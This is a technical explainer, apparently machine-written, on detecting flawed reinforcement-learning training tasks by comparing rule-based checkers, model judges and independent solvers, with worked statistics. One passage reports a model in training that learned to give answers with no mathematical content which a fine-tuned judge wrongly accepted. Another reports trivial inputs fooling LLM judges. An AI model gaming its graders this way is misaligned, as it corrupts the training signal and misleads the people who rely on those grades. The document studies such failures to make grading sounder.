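# Cross-checking rule-based checkers and model judges to find flawed training tasks

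## How training tasks are graded and how they can be flawed

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that a computer can confirm as correct. The problems come mostly from mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. Its training set had roughly 30,000 problems: grade-school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned 0, while later papers generally use 1 and 0.

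*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made rule-based grading popular. It required the model to put the final answer to a math problem in a box, where a program could find it, and ran the model's code against tests prepared beforehand. This grading needs no human annotators, and most researchers assumed that the reward would be hard for a model to game. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in this kind of grading, and its findings cast doubt on that assumption.

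A training task is a problem statement together with whatever grades the answers to it. A response is one complete attempt at the task by a model, and a grader is anything that decides whether a response is correct. Some graders are rule-based checkers, which are programs that apply fixed rules. Others are model judges, which are language models asked whether a response is correct, with or without being given the stored answer. A grader's verdict on a response is accept, reject, or no verdict if the grader crashed or could not parse its input.

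### From verdicts to training

The model samples several responses to the same task, with enough randomness that they differ. The grader gives each one a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then makes responses that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* responses is

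A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of that response and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, so that the division still works when all the rewards are equal.) Every word of a response gets the same advantage, so the good steps in a rejected response go down along with the bad ones.

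If the grader accepts two responses in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each accepted response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of about −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero. An accepted response has a larger advantage when fewer responses in the group are accepted. If the grader had accepted seven of the eight, each of the seven would have had an advantage of only 0.38.

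Suppose a third response in the first group was also correct, but the grader rejected it. With the right verdict, all three correct responses would have had an advantage of 1.29. Instead, the third has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes a correct answer less likely. The error also lowers the group's average, so training reinforces the other two more than it should.

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task's rewards. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, graded 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small open model. Under the most lenient of four rule-based checkers, about 65 percent of the groups had uniform rewards. That checker accepted 26 percent of responses overall, so it accepted all eight in at most 26 percent of groups and rejected all eight in at least 38 percent. Many of those problems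 were presumably too hard for the model, but a wrong answer key would also produce a reward of zero for all eight responses.

### The parts of a task and how they fail

A typical math task has a statement, which the model reads, and an answer key, which is the reference answer that the grader treats as correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the checker as a program that extracts a piece of text from the model's response, normalizes it (removes differences of form, such as stray spaces) and compares the result with the key. In a programming task, the checker instead runs the model's code against a set of tests.

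A common rule for grading GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is to take the last number in the response as the answer. This rule can fail when a correct response ends by restating a figure from the question. If the response ends with "so she spends 12 dollars of her original 20", the checker extracts 20 instead of 12 and marks the response wrong.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) sorts the invalid questions found in the study into incorrect answer keys, grading issues and ambiguous questions. Benchmarks are used to measure models rather than train them, but training tasks are graded the same way, and the same three faults occur in them.

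An answer key can be wrong or incomplete. If a task asks how many pencils there are in 7 packs of 12 and the key lists 74, every response that gives the right answer, 84, fails. Keys can be wrong because of bad arithmetic or careless copying. Truong and colleagues found multiple-choice questions that had lost their correct option when someone cut the choices from five to four, and a Thai exam question in which text recognition had apparently turned the numeral seven into a three. An incomplete key is a subtler flaw. "Find a number whose square is 49" has two valid answers, so a response of −7 fails if the key lists only 7.

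**A checker can reject a correct answer because of its format.** Suppose a task asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. If the answer key has "0.5" and the response is "1/2", a checker that compares the two strings character by character rejects it. Truong and colleagues found a similar error in a GSM8K question that gives prices in the form $0.25 and asks for a total. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though "$7.00" matches the question's format. Xin's audit of math checkers found expressions that a checker accepted on their own but rejected with a period at the end.

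A task can be flawed because its question has two defensible readings. For example, a question might say that Tom runs every other day for a week and ask how many days he runs. The answer is four if he starts on the first day and three if he starts on the second. If the answer key is 4, a grader will reject a response of 3, however carefully it compares the response with the key, even though 3 is correct under the second reading.

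The categories in this list can overlap. One could say that the square-root task has an incomplete key, or that its question should have asked for a positive number. Whoever repairs the task has to choose between editing the key and editing the question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training on wrong keys lowers a model's accuracy. They trace wrong rewards to two failures, a bad key or a bad checker. Under that scheme, the task about Tom's running has a bad key. It seems better to keep ambiguity separate, because changing the key from 4 to 3 would only shift the wrong grades to the other half of the responses.

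The checker's fault makes the task flawed only as long as that checker grades it. The coin question and its answer key are fine, so replacing the checker with one that can convert fractions fixes the task.

### What a single grader cannot show

A false positive occurs when a grader accepts an incorrect response, and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The denominators are easy to confuse. For example, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of a checker's rejections that were mistaken, which is not a false negative rate because the denominator is all rejections rather than all correct responses.

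"Correct" in these definitions means actually correct, whether or not the answer matches the key. If the key is wrong, a checker that compares answers to it perfectly still produces a false negative on every right answer and a false positive on every response that matches the key. In the pencil task, suppose that seven of eight responses give 84 and one gives the wrong answer, 74. The checker rewards only the wrong response, whose advantage is 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. "Correct" also refers only to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wanted valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps would also count as a false positive.

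Someone who has only the verdicts of one grader cannot tell these cases apart. Here are four rejections, using the invented tasks above:

| What went wrong | Final answer in the response | Answer key | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscalculated | 82 | 84 | reject |
| The key is wrong | 84 | 74 | reject |
| The checker cannot match the notation | 1/2 | 0.5 | reject |
| The response took the other reading | 3 | 4 | reject |

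The zero in the first row is deserved, but the zeros in the other three rows each come from a flaw in the task. The training algorithm receives only the last column, so it cannot distinguish them.

Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One checker in Xin's audit allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, a sensible allowance for rounding, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer key had 10,000. The record of verdicts does not distinguish this mistake from a correct accept.

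The third verdict preserves some information about grader failures by recording when the grader breaks down. Xin keeps a crash or a timeout separate from a rejection, because a program that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all correctly. But the third verdict does not show when a grader misreads an answer without crashing.

Sampling more responses and grading them with the same checker does not help much either. The checker applies the same rules to each response, and responses to one task tend to put their answers in similar forms, so a checker that misgrades one is likely to misgrade others. In the groups of eight, Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a single checker's errors on different responses to the same task. Part of that correlation may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the form of the answers, and the study does not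 separate the two. Either way, eight rejections from one checker are much weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be.

### Comparing graders

Cross-checking means running several graders on the same responses and inspecting the tasks on which their verdicts differ. This sometimes reveals flaws that a single grader cannot. For example, if a string-matching checker rejects "1/2" and a model judge accepts it, the task is worth inspecting.

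*KisMATH* (2025) compared the answer keys for 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K problems with responses from OpenAI's o3. By checking the disagreements, the researchers found 11 wrong keys, which they corrected, and 9 ambiguous questions, which they removed. Xu and colleagues were looking for a rule-based checker's mistakes when they asked two model judges to re-examine responses it had rejected. The judges also identified three questions whose keys were wrong.

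Both graders need to grade the same responses, including those the rule-based checker has already accepted. *StudyBench* (2026), a test built on textbook and olympiad material, used a model judge only on answers that the checker had rejected. The judge accepted 1,753 of those 5,981 answers. The researchers assumed that it would also have accepted the 739 answers that the checker had accepted. That may be a reasonable way to save work when scoring a benchmark, but it leaves out comparisons that could reveal a lax checker or a wrong answer key that matches a wrong response.

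Cross-checking can flag a sound task because one grader made an error, as when o3, serving as a judge in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right. It can also miss a flawed task when the graders make the same mistake. For example, graders that rely on the same wrong answer key will all reject the same correct answer.

Much of the procedure is designed to work within those limits. The first steps are to choose graders that are likely to fail in different ways, run them on the same responses and measure how often they disagree. Each disagreement then has to be traced to its cause. Tasks that involve writing code or using software tools need separate treatment because they are graded with tests instead of an answer key. The answer that models give most often can also be compared with the key. The next steps are to set a threshold for flagging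 a task as suspect and to correct for graders that share the same mistakes. Decisions about whether to repair, relabel or remove a flagged task should wait until these steps are done, as should any judgment about how much the procedure has established.

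## Choosing graders that fail in different ways

Two graders are worth running together if they are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same response. That depends largely on what each one receives. A rule-based checker receives the response's final answer and the answer key. It either compares them as strings or parses them as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal (symbolic comparison). A model judge with the key receives the same two answers and usually the question. A judge without the key receives only the question and the response, so it has to work out whether the answer is right. An independent solver is a model that answers the question without receiving the response or the key. A checker or judge then compares the solver's answer with both.

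### Graders that share a wrong key

In the pencil task, the right answer is 84, but the key lists 74. A string checker, a symbolic checker, and a judge that compares the response with the key as instructed all wrongly reject a response of 84. Because they agree, nobody has a reason to look at the task. An independent solver that answers 84 would provide that reason, because its answer differs from the key.

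Making the graders more careful would remove disagreements about formatting, but it would not expose a wrong key. Any two graders that compare answers with the key perfectly will give identical verdicts, whether or not the key is right.

A judge might still notice that the key is wrong and ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by replacing the keys in four sets of factual questions with wrong answers and telling thirteen judges to grade by the new keys. For each question, the judges saw one answer that matched the wrong key and one that matched the original. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the key fell from 98.5 percent to 49.8 percent when the new key was a random answer of the same type. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50 percent. GPT-5, however, followed the wrong keys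 95 to 100 percent of the time on all four sets.

Lee and colleagues treat GPT-4o's behavior as a failure, since a judge with a key is supposed to use it. The same behavior would help someone looking for wrong keys, but it had mostly disappeared in the newer model. It was also weaker when the wrong key was plausible, with GPT-4o following the key 77 to 90 percent of the time. Wrong keys in real training tasks are presumably more often plausible than random, because they come from slips in arithmetic or copying. Judges with the key do sometimes catch a wrong one, as three cases in Xu and colleagues' audit show, but this is too unreliable to plan around, so at least one grader has to work without the key.

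### How often rules reject correct answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of rules and judges. The study used 1,000 problems from each of four math datasets and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in total. GPT-4o labeled each response as matching the answer key or not. As a check, two people labeled 1,000 examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both GPT-4o and the people assumed the key was correct, so the study measures how well graders apply a key and cannot detect a wrong one.

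The researchers ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model. Precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was about 99 percent or higher for all three. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepted, was lower. The simplest checker, which mostly matches strings, averaged 86 percent recall, and only 78 percent on Skywork-OR1, a dataset of harder problems. The 86 percent figure is often quoted for rule-based checkers in general, but the two checkers that parse mathematical notation averaged 92 and 93 percent. Their recall was also lowest on Skywork-OR1, at 86 and 88 percent.

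Some of the mistakes are hard to prevent with rules. In one problem the key was π/4 and the response was 45°. These are the same angle, but recognizing that requires knowing that the question asks for an angle. Recall also fell as the responding models got stronger. For models that write long chains of reasoning, it averaged 92 percent under Hugging Face's Math-Verify, one of the two parsing checkers. Huang and colleagues say this is because stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers the rules are more likely to misread. On a set of general science questions, the three checkers accepted only 35 to 58 percent of the correct responses.

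Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each problem in a collection of over 250,000 and kept the 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required format but failed a rule-based checker. Two judges with the answer key re-graded these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5 percent) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and found one mistake. They did not report a similar check of the responses that the judges left rejected, so the true share of correct responses may be somewhat higher.

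The wrong rejections affected 42 percent of the problems that had any rejected response. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The checker's settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations in Xin's audit accepted between 54 and 95 percent of equivalent rewrites of the key.

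Acceptance by a rule-based checker is strong evidence that a response matches the key, but rejection is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Rechecking rejections with a judge

One remedy is to let the rules grade first and run a model judge only on the responses they reject. This keeps most of the rules' precision and avoids judging every response. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a small general-purpose model of 1.5 billion parameters. On DeepScaleR, the dataset they used for training, the judge recovered half of the correct responses that Math-Verify had rejected, but 30 percent of the responses the judge accepted were wrong. The combination raised recall from 93.5 to 96.8 percent and lowered precision from 99.5 to 98.6 percent.

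They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each reward. It averaged 57.3 on six math benchmarks with the combined grader and 55.0 with the rules alone, but the combined grader made training take 25.7 percent longer. Xu and colleagues got a similar gain, 2.6 to 2.8 points, from a small judge trained for the purpose. Their judge gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and it added only 6 percent to the training time. Cross-checking takes more computation, because the judge has to grade the accepted responses too.

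Huang and colleagues also tried to improve their small judge by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of correct verdicts. On the responses that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. But it failed as a source of rewards. After about 450 training steps the rewards suddenly rose, while GPT-4o's grades on a sample of the same training problems did not, and later fell steeply. The judge accepted certain answers with no mathematical content, and the model had learned to give them. The model's best benchmark average was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

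GRPO makes this kind of exploit spread quickly on hard problems, where an empty answer may be the only response in its group that the judge accepts.

The fine-tuned judge was generative, so it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly. When Huang and colleagues trained with a discriminative judge called xVerify, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's until the end, and accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that a misleading answer has more text to influence when the judge writes out its reasoning. Discriminative judges may also learn to ignore superficial features of an answer, because they are trained mainly to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

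The evidence for preferring discriminative judges comes from only a few runs. Training with another fine-tuned generative judge, general-verifier, beat training with the rule-based checker on two math datasets and showed no signs of exploitation. The original small judge was not exploited either, even though contentless answers often fooled it in direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find those answers. If so, a stronger model might find them.

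Even large models can be fooled when used as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which trivial inputs containing no answer fooled Llama-3-70B 81 percent of the time on average and GPT-4o 15 percent of the time. Testing any candidate judge on such inputs before relying on it is therefore worthwhile. Cross-checking a model with the judge that supplied its training rewards also seems unwise, because the model may have learned what that judge wrongly accepts.

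### Newer judges

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the judges were small. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports a newer comparison across four test sets. Math-Verify was right 65.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-Mini, given the key, was right 91.0 percent.

The gap would be smaller on ordinary math tasks, because the test sets include science questions, sequences and answers in words, which a math parser is not designed to handle. Some were also selected for difficulty. To build one of these, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, started with over a million responses and removed those on which three smaller judges agreed. After a second round of judging, they sent the responses still in dispute to people, who found some ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Every judge had the key, so a response graded against a wrong key would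 have been removed at the first step if all three agreed on the grade.

Zhao and colleagues also built a set of rules that can abstain. Each rule covers a narrow type of answer, such as a number with units, and returns correct, incorrect or no decision. GPT-5.4-Mini grades only the responses on which every rule abstains. This combination was right 93.1 percent of the time and needed about a third fewer calls to the judge. Abstention helps with cross-checking because it separates a mismatch between answers from a case that no rule covers. An ordinary checker often rejects both.

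### Which way each grader errs

Gupta and Joshi found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct responses, while generative judges mostly err by accepting incorrect ones. In one study of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones. A model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct responses and accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect ones.

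These rates affect what a disagreement is likely to mean. Suppose the two graders see 500 correct and 500 incorrect responses, and that their errors are independent:

- The checker rejects and the judge accepts about 44 correct responses. These are the checker's mistakes, which the comparison is meant to find.
- The checker rejects and the judge accepts 168 incorrect responses.
- The checker accepts and the judge rejects about 73 correct responses.

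Only 44 of the roughly 284 disagreements (15 percent) come from checker errors, and the rest come from judge errors. If the judge made each type of error only 2 percent of the time, there would be about 70 disagreements, 51 of them from checker errors. A weak judge does fail differently from the rules, but most of its failures waste the reviewer's time.

Comparisons between judges show the same problem. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), experts examined cases where an older judge, Omni-Judge, disagreed with GPT-5 mini on olympiad-level problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a cheaper system for grading proofs. The two disagreed on 17 solutions, and GPT-5.4 was right about 13. In 10 of those 13, the cheaper system had accepted a proof with an important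 step missing.

Small models can still be adequate judges of short math answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 of them, and the best, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90 percent of the time. The top models reached 92 to 97 percent on math but only 76 to 80 percent on a test of common sense.

Some model-based graders lean towards rejecting. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores math solutions, accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect responses in one test but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. When such a grader disagreed with the rules, it would usually be rejecting a response that the rules accept. A wrong answer key that happens to match a wrong response produces the same pattern, so a reviewer looking for wrong keys would see many false alarms. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a grader checks and who built it. Measuring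 the direction on a small hand-checked sample is safer than assuming it from the type of grader.

The same judge can also accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Liu and colleagues cataloged over 30 patterns of error. For example, judges accept an equivalent but unsimplified expression when the task was to simplify. They also reject a response that gives one valid answer because the key lists several, even when any one is enough.

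### Judges without the key

A judge without the key can only rely on what it is able to work out. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model such a judge as a hidden solver: it answers the question itself and accepts the response if the two answers match. Suppose there are *k* possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability *c*, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. It then accepts a correct response with probability *c* and an incorrect one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1). Its ability to tell them apart is

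AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1))

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. With four options and *c* = 0.7, the judge accepts 70 percent of correct responses and 10 percent of incorrect ones, so the AUC is 0.80. With *c* = 0.25, it accepts 25 percent of each, so the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

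The formula gives an upper limit when models tend to make the same mistakes. If 40 percent of the wrong answers the judge grades are ones it would have given itself, the AUC in the first example drops from 0.80 to 0.65. Shared mistakes are less of a problem when the answer is a number or a phrase, because two independent errors rarely coincide. The AUC then approaches (1 + c) / 2, or 0.85 in this example. Other things being equal, a judge without the answer key is therefore more useful on open-ended questions than on multiple choice.

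Chen and colleagues found that judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. Published benchmark scores overstated the judges' competence, so having a candidate judge solve a sample of the actual tasks is a better test. A judge can also look better than it is by recognizing easy questions, since most responses to those are correct. Comparing its verdicts on correct and incorrect responses to the same question removes this effect.

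In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as judges on 12 benchmarks without giving them the answer key. The judges were much better at recognizing correct responses to easy problems than to hard ones, and they missed more errors when a stronger model had written the response. Gupta and Joshi quote the study's false negative rates, which rose from 0.6 percent of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0 percent on the hardest. This is a problem for finding wrong keys, because the judge is supposed to help separate tasks with wrong keys from tasks that are merely hard, and it may reject correct responses on the hard tasks too.

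Asking the judge to solve the problem first is only a partial remedy. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this helped judges catch wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they did worse when it was wrong because they graded against it.

The hidden-solver model can be too pessimistic. Checking that (−7)² is 49 takes less skill than solving an equation, and Chen and colleagues exclude tasks where such a quick check is enough. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems. Each model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but judging one step is easier than judging a whole solution.

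Judges without an answer key can also find errors in human labels. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that a dataset listed as correct but model judges had rejected. When the judge was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of these rejections pointed to a critical error that the annotators had missed.

### Independent solvers

An independent solver never sees the response, so a persuasive but faulty argument cannot mislead it. It can also use less compute than a judge, because a judge has to run on every response, while one solution can be compared with all the responses to a task.

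This approach has exposed wrong keys in a real exam. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question where at most one model's answer matched the key. Two of the 25 multiple-choice keys in a high-school exam were wrong. The other questions with very low scores had correct keys. Some were difficult, and others depended on an image or another question that the models could not see.

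A solver's disagreement with the answer key is a reason to check the task, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to answer 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. Some of those keys may well be right, because when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time.

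Shared errors seem less common in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 math problems, but was on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of those six answers were actually correct but in a different form from the key, so a strict string checker is a poor choice for comparing a solver's answer with the key.

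*MathDuels* (2026) adds a step. When any solver disagrees with the key, another model receives the question, the key, all the different answers and the reasoning behind them. It decides whether the question has a unique answer and which candidate is correct, and it can overrule the key or discard the problem. Because it can overrule the key, this judge is much more useful for finding wrong keys than one that only checks whether an answer matches. The step does not run if every solver gives the same wrong answer as the key.

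### Putting a set together

For tasks with short answers, a reasonable set is a symbolic checker, a strong model judge that sees the answer key, and an independent solver from a different model family. If a model wrote the answer keys, the solver should not be that model or a closely related one, since it might repeat the same mistakes. The checker and the judge use the same key, so their disagreements are mostly about how to compare answers. Disagreements between the judge and the solver are more likely to come from a problem with the key, the question or the solver's answer. A judge without the key can replace the solver when answers are easier to check than to find.

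The table covers tasks with an answer key and leaves out graders for code, which run tests instead.

| Grader | What it receives | Usual error | Cost | Flaw it can help expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String or symbolic checker | Final answer and key | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Almost nothing | Few by itself; its acceptances help catch a judge that is too strict |
| Judge with the key | Final answer and key, usually the question | Often accepts wrong answers, though some judges lean towards rejecting | One model call per response; a small model may do for short math answers | A checker that misreads format or notation |
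| Judge without the key | Question and response | Rejects correct answers to hard questions; misses strong models' errors | One call per response to a model that can solve or check the task | A wrong or incomplete key |
| Independent solver | Question only | Gives a wrong answer, sometimes the same one as other models | At least one full solution per task, plus a comparison | A wrong key, or an ambiguous question if repeated solutions differ |

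## Running the graders on the same responses and measuring disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires all the graders to grade the same responses, so the first step is to collect a fixed set of responses from at least two models. One should be the model in training, because the graders will have to handle its answers. The other should be stronger and preferably from a different family.

The stronger model helps because many flaws show up only when some responses are correct. If a model solves a task 10 percent of the time, eight responses include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. Sixteen responses raise that to 81 percent, but a model that solves the task 70 percent of the time reaches 91 percent with two. A second model also tends to write its answers differently, which can reveal more answer formats that the checker misgrades.

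The next step is to save the full text of the responses before any grader runs. If each grader received fresh responses, a difference in verdicts might come from the responses instead of the graders. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a user generate responses without scoring them, then run several graders on the saved log and append each one's scores, as UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains. Grading during generation is riskier because, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the option to retry after an error can produce a new response as well as a new grade.

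### The verdict table

Every grader then grades every response, and the results go into a table with one row for each combination of task, response and grader. Suppose a task says that a train leaves at 2:15 and arrives at 3:45, and asks how long the journey takes. The answer key is "90 minutes". Some of the rows might look like this:

| Task | Response | Final answer | Grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
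| train | 1 | 90 minutes | checker | accept |
| train | 1 | 90 minutes | judge with key | accept |
| train | 2 | 1.5 hours | checker | reject |
| train | 2 | 1.5 hours | judge with key | accept |
| train | 3 | 1 h 30 min | checker | reject |
| train | 3 | 1 h 30 min | judge with key | no verdict |

An independent solver fits into the same table, with the comparison between its answer and each response as the verdict.

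"No verdict" needs its own value because a grader's failure is not evidence about the response. UK AISI's Inspect marks a response incorrect if the model ignores the required answer format. If Inspect cannot extract a grade from a model judge's output, it leaves the response unscored and excludes it from the accuracy figure. Averaging can still hide these failures because, by default, a sample with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt counts as correct. The individual rows should therefore be kept.

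A comparison of two graders should use only the responses that both judged, and should report how many were excluded. Xin compared four checker configurations on 31,266 pairs of equivalent expressions. Two of the checkers disagreed on 0.4 percent of the pairs that both could judge, but one of them gave no verdict on 12.7 percent of all pairs. Counting those missing verdicts as rejections could have raised the disagreement rate to as much as 13 percent.

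The grader column should identify the grader's exact version, prompt, sampling settings and rules for extracting an answer. In Xin's comparison, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs, so the library's name alone is not enough to identify how it grades. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* describes how PyRIT, the company's tool for testing AI systems, automatically computes an identifier from the grader's type, prompts and underlying model, so a change to any of them produces a new identifier. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the limit on the judge's output length and the share of invalid responses.

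A judge's prompt can matter as much as a checker's settings. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice assistants, compared a model judge with a program on 88 calls. They agreed on 76 calls when the judge assessed general statements about what should have happened, and on 85 when it answered explicit checks and saw the same evidence as the program. In some of the remaining errors, the judge's verdict contradicted the evidence it had quoted, so its explanations are worth saving too.

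Storing only the number of graders that accepted each response discards information about which graders accepted it. If two of four models accept a response, the count is the same whichever two they are, even if one pair is much more reliable. In an example of labeling toxic text, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that recording which model cast each vote roughly halved the range of possible values for the share of toxic items.

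### The comparison that a cascade leaves out

A cascade, in which the judge sees only what the rules reject, leaves part of this comparison unobserved. For *StudyBench*, the researchers sampled 24 responses from one model, Qwen3-8B, to each of 280 physics sub-problems, for a total of 6,720. With the judge's missing verdicts filled in by assumption, the results were:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
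|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 739 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 739 |
| Rules reject | 1,753 | 4,228 | 5,981 |
| Total | 2,492 | 4,228 | 6,720 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the two graders give the same verdict. Here it is (739 + 4,228) / 6,720, or 73.9 percent.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the graders' verdicts had nothing to do with each other, because both reject most responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

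κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement that two unrelated graders would reach if each accepted as often as these do. For StudyBench the steps are:

- The rules accept 739 / 6,720 = 0.110 of the responses, and the judge accepts 2,492 / 6,720 = 0.371.
- By chance, both would accept 0.110 × 0.371 = 0.041 of them.
- By chance, both would reject 0.890 × 0.629 = 0.560 of them.
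- The expected agreement p_e is 0.041 + 0.560 = 0.601.
- Kappa is (0.739 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.35.

Both figures assume that the judge rejected none of the 739 responses the rules accepted, which is the most favorable assumption possible. If the judge had rejected 148 of them (20 percent), agreement would be 71.7 percent and kappa 0.26. If it had rejected all of them, agreement would be 62.9 percent and kappa −0.18. Such an extreme result is unlikely, because rules that accept a response are usually right that it matches the key, but the data do not rule it out.

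The researchers also report that the rules have a precision of 1 and a recall of 29.65 percent, treating the cascade's final verdicts as the truth. The precision is guaranteed by the cascade's design. Because the cascade never overturns an acceptance by the rules, their precision would be 1 however many wrong answers they accepted.

The result is also less certain than the number of responses suggests. Responses to the same task tend to be graded alike, and one model wrote all of these. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors. By a standard formula, eight responses to one task with that correlation would carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent responses. A confidence interval for agreement should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, not individual responses.

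Medical researchers call the cascade's problem partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the usual form, in which patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination than those with a negative one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

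Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. If the biopsied people are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught only 57 percent. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the five cancers found in the 40 biopsied people with normal scans. If there had been two, the estimate would be 77 percent, and if there had been eight, 45 percent. A cascade doesn't allow even this correction, because it checks nobody in one of the groups.

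The remedy is to send a random share of the accepted responses to the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that does the reverse, sending about 10 percent of the checker's rejections to a small model judge to estimate the false negative rate. If StudyBench's judge had graded 74 of the 739 acceptances and rejected 4, the estimate for the empty cell would be about 40. If it had rejected none, the true share could still be as high as 4 percent. (When a random sample of *n* contains no cases, 3/*n* is roughly the 95 percent upper limit.)

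A sample of this kind corrects the figures for the whole dataset, but it may miss a task whose answer key is wrong. It is better to draw at least one accepted response from every task that has any, and to weight each response by the number of acceptances it represents. Often the judge can grade every response, which for StudyBench would have taken only 12 percent more calls.

### What agreement and kappa hide

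Raw agreement can look high because both graders accept or reject almost everything. Kappa corrects for this, but it can look low in the same situation even when the graders rarely disagree. Suppose two graders disagree on 70 of 1,000 responses, 35 in each direction, so that they agree on 93 percent. Kappa is 0.86 if each grader accepts half of the responses, but only 0.19 if each accepts 95.5 percent.

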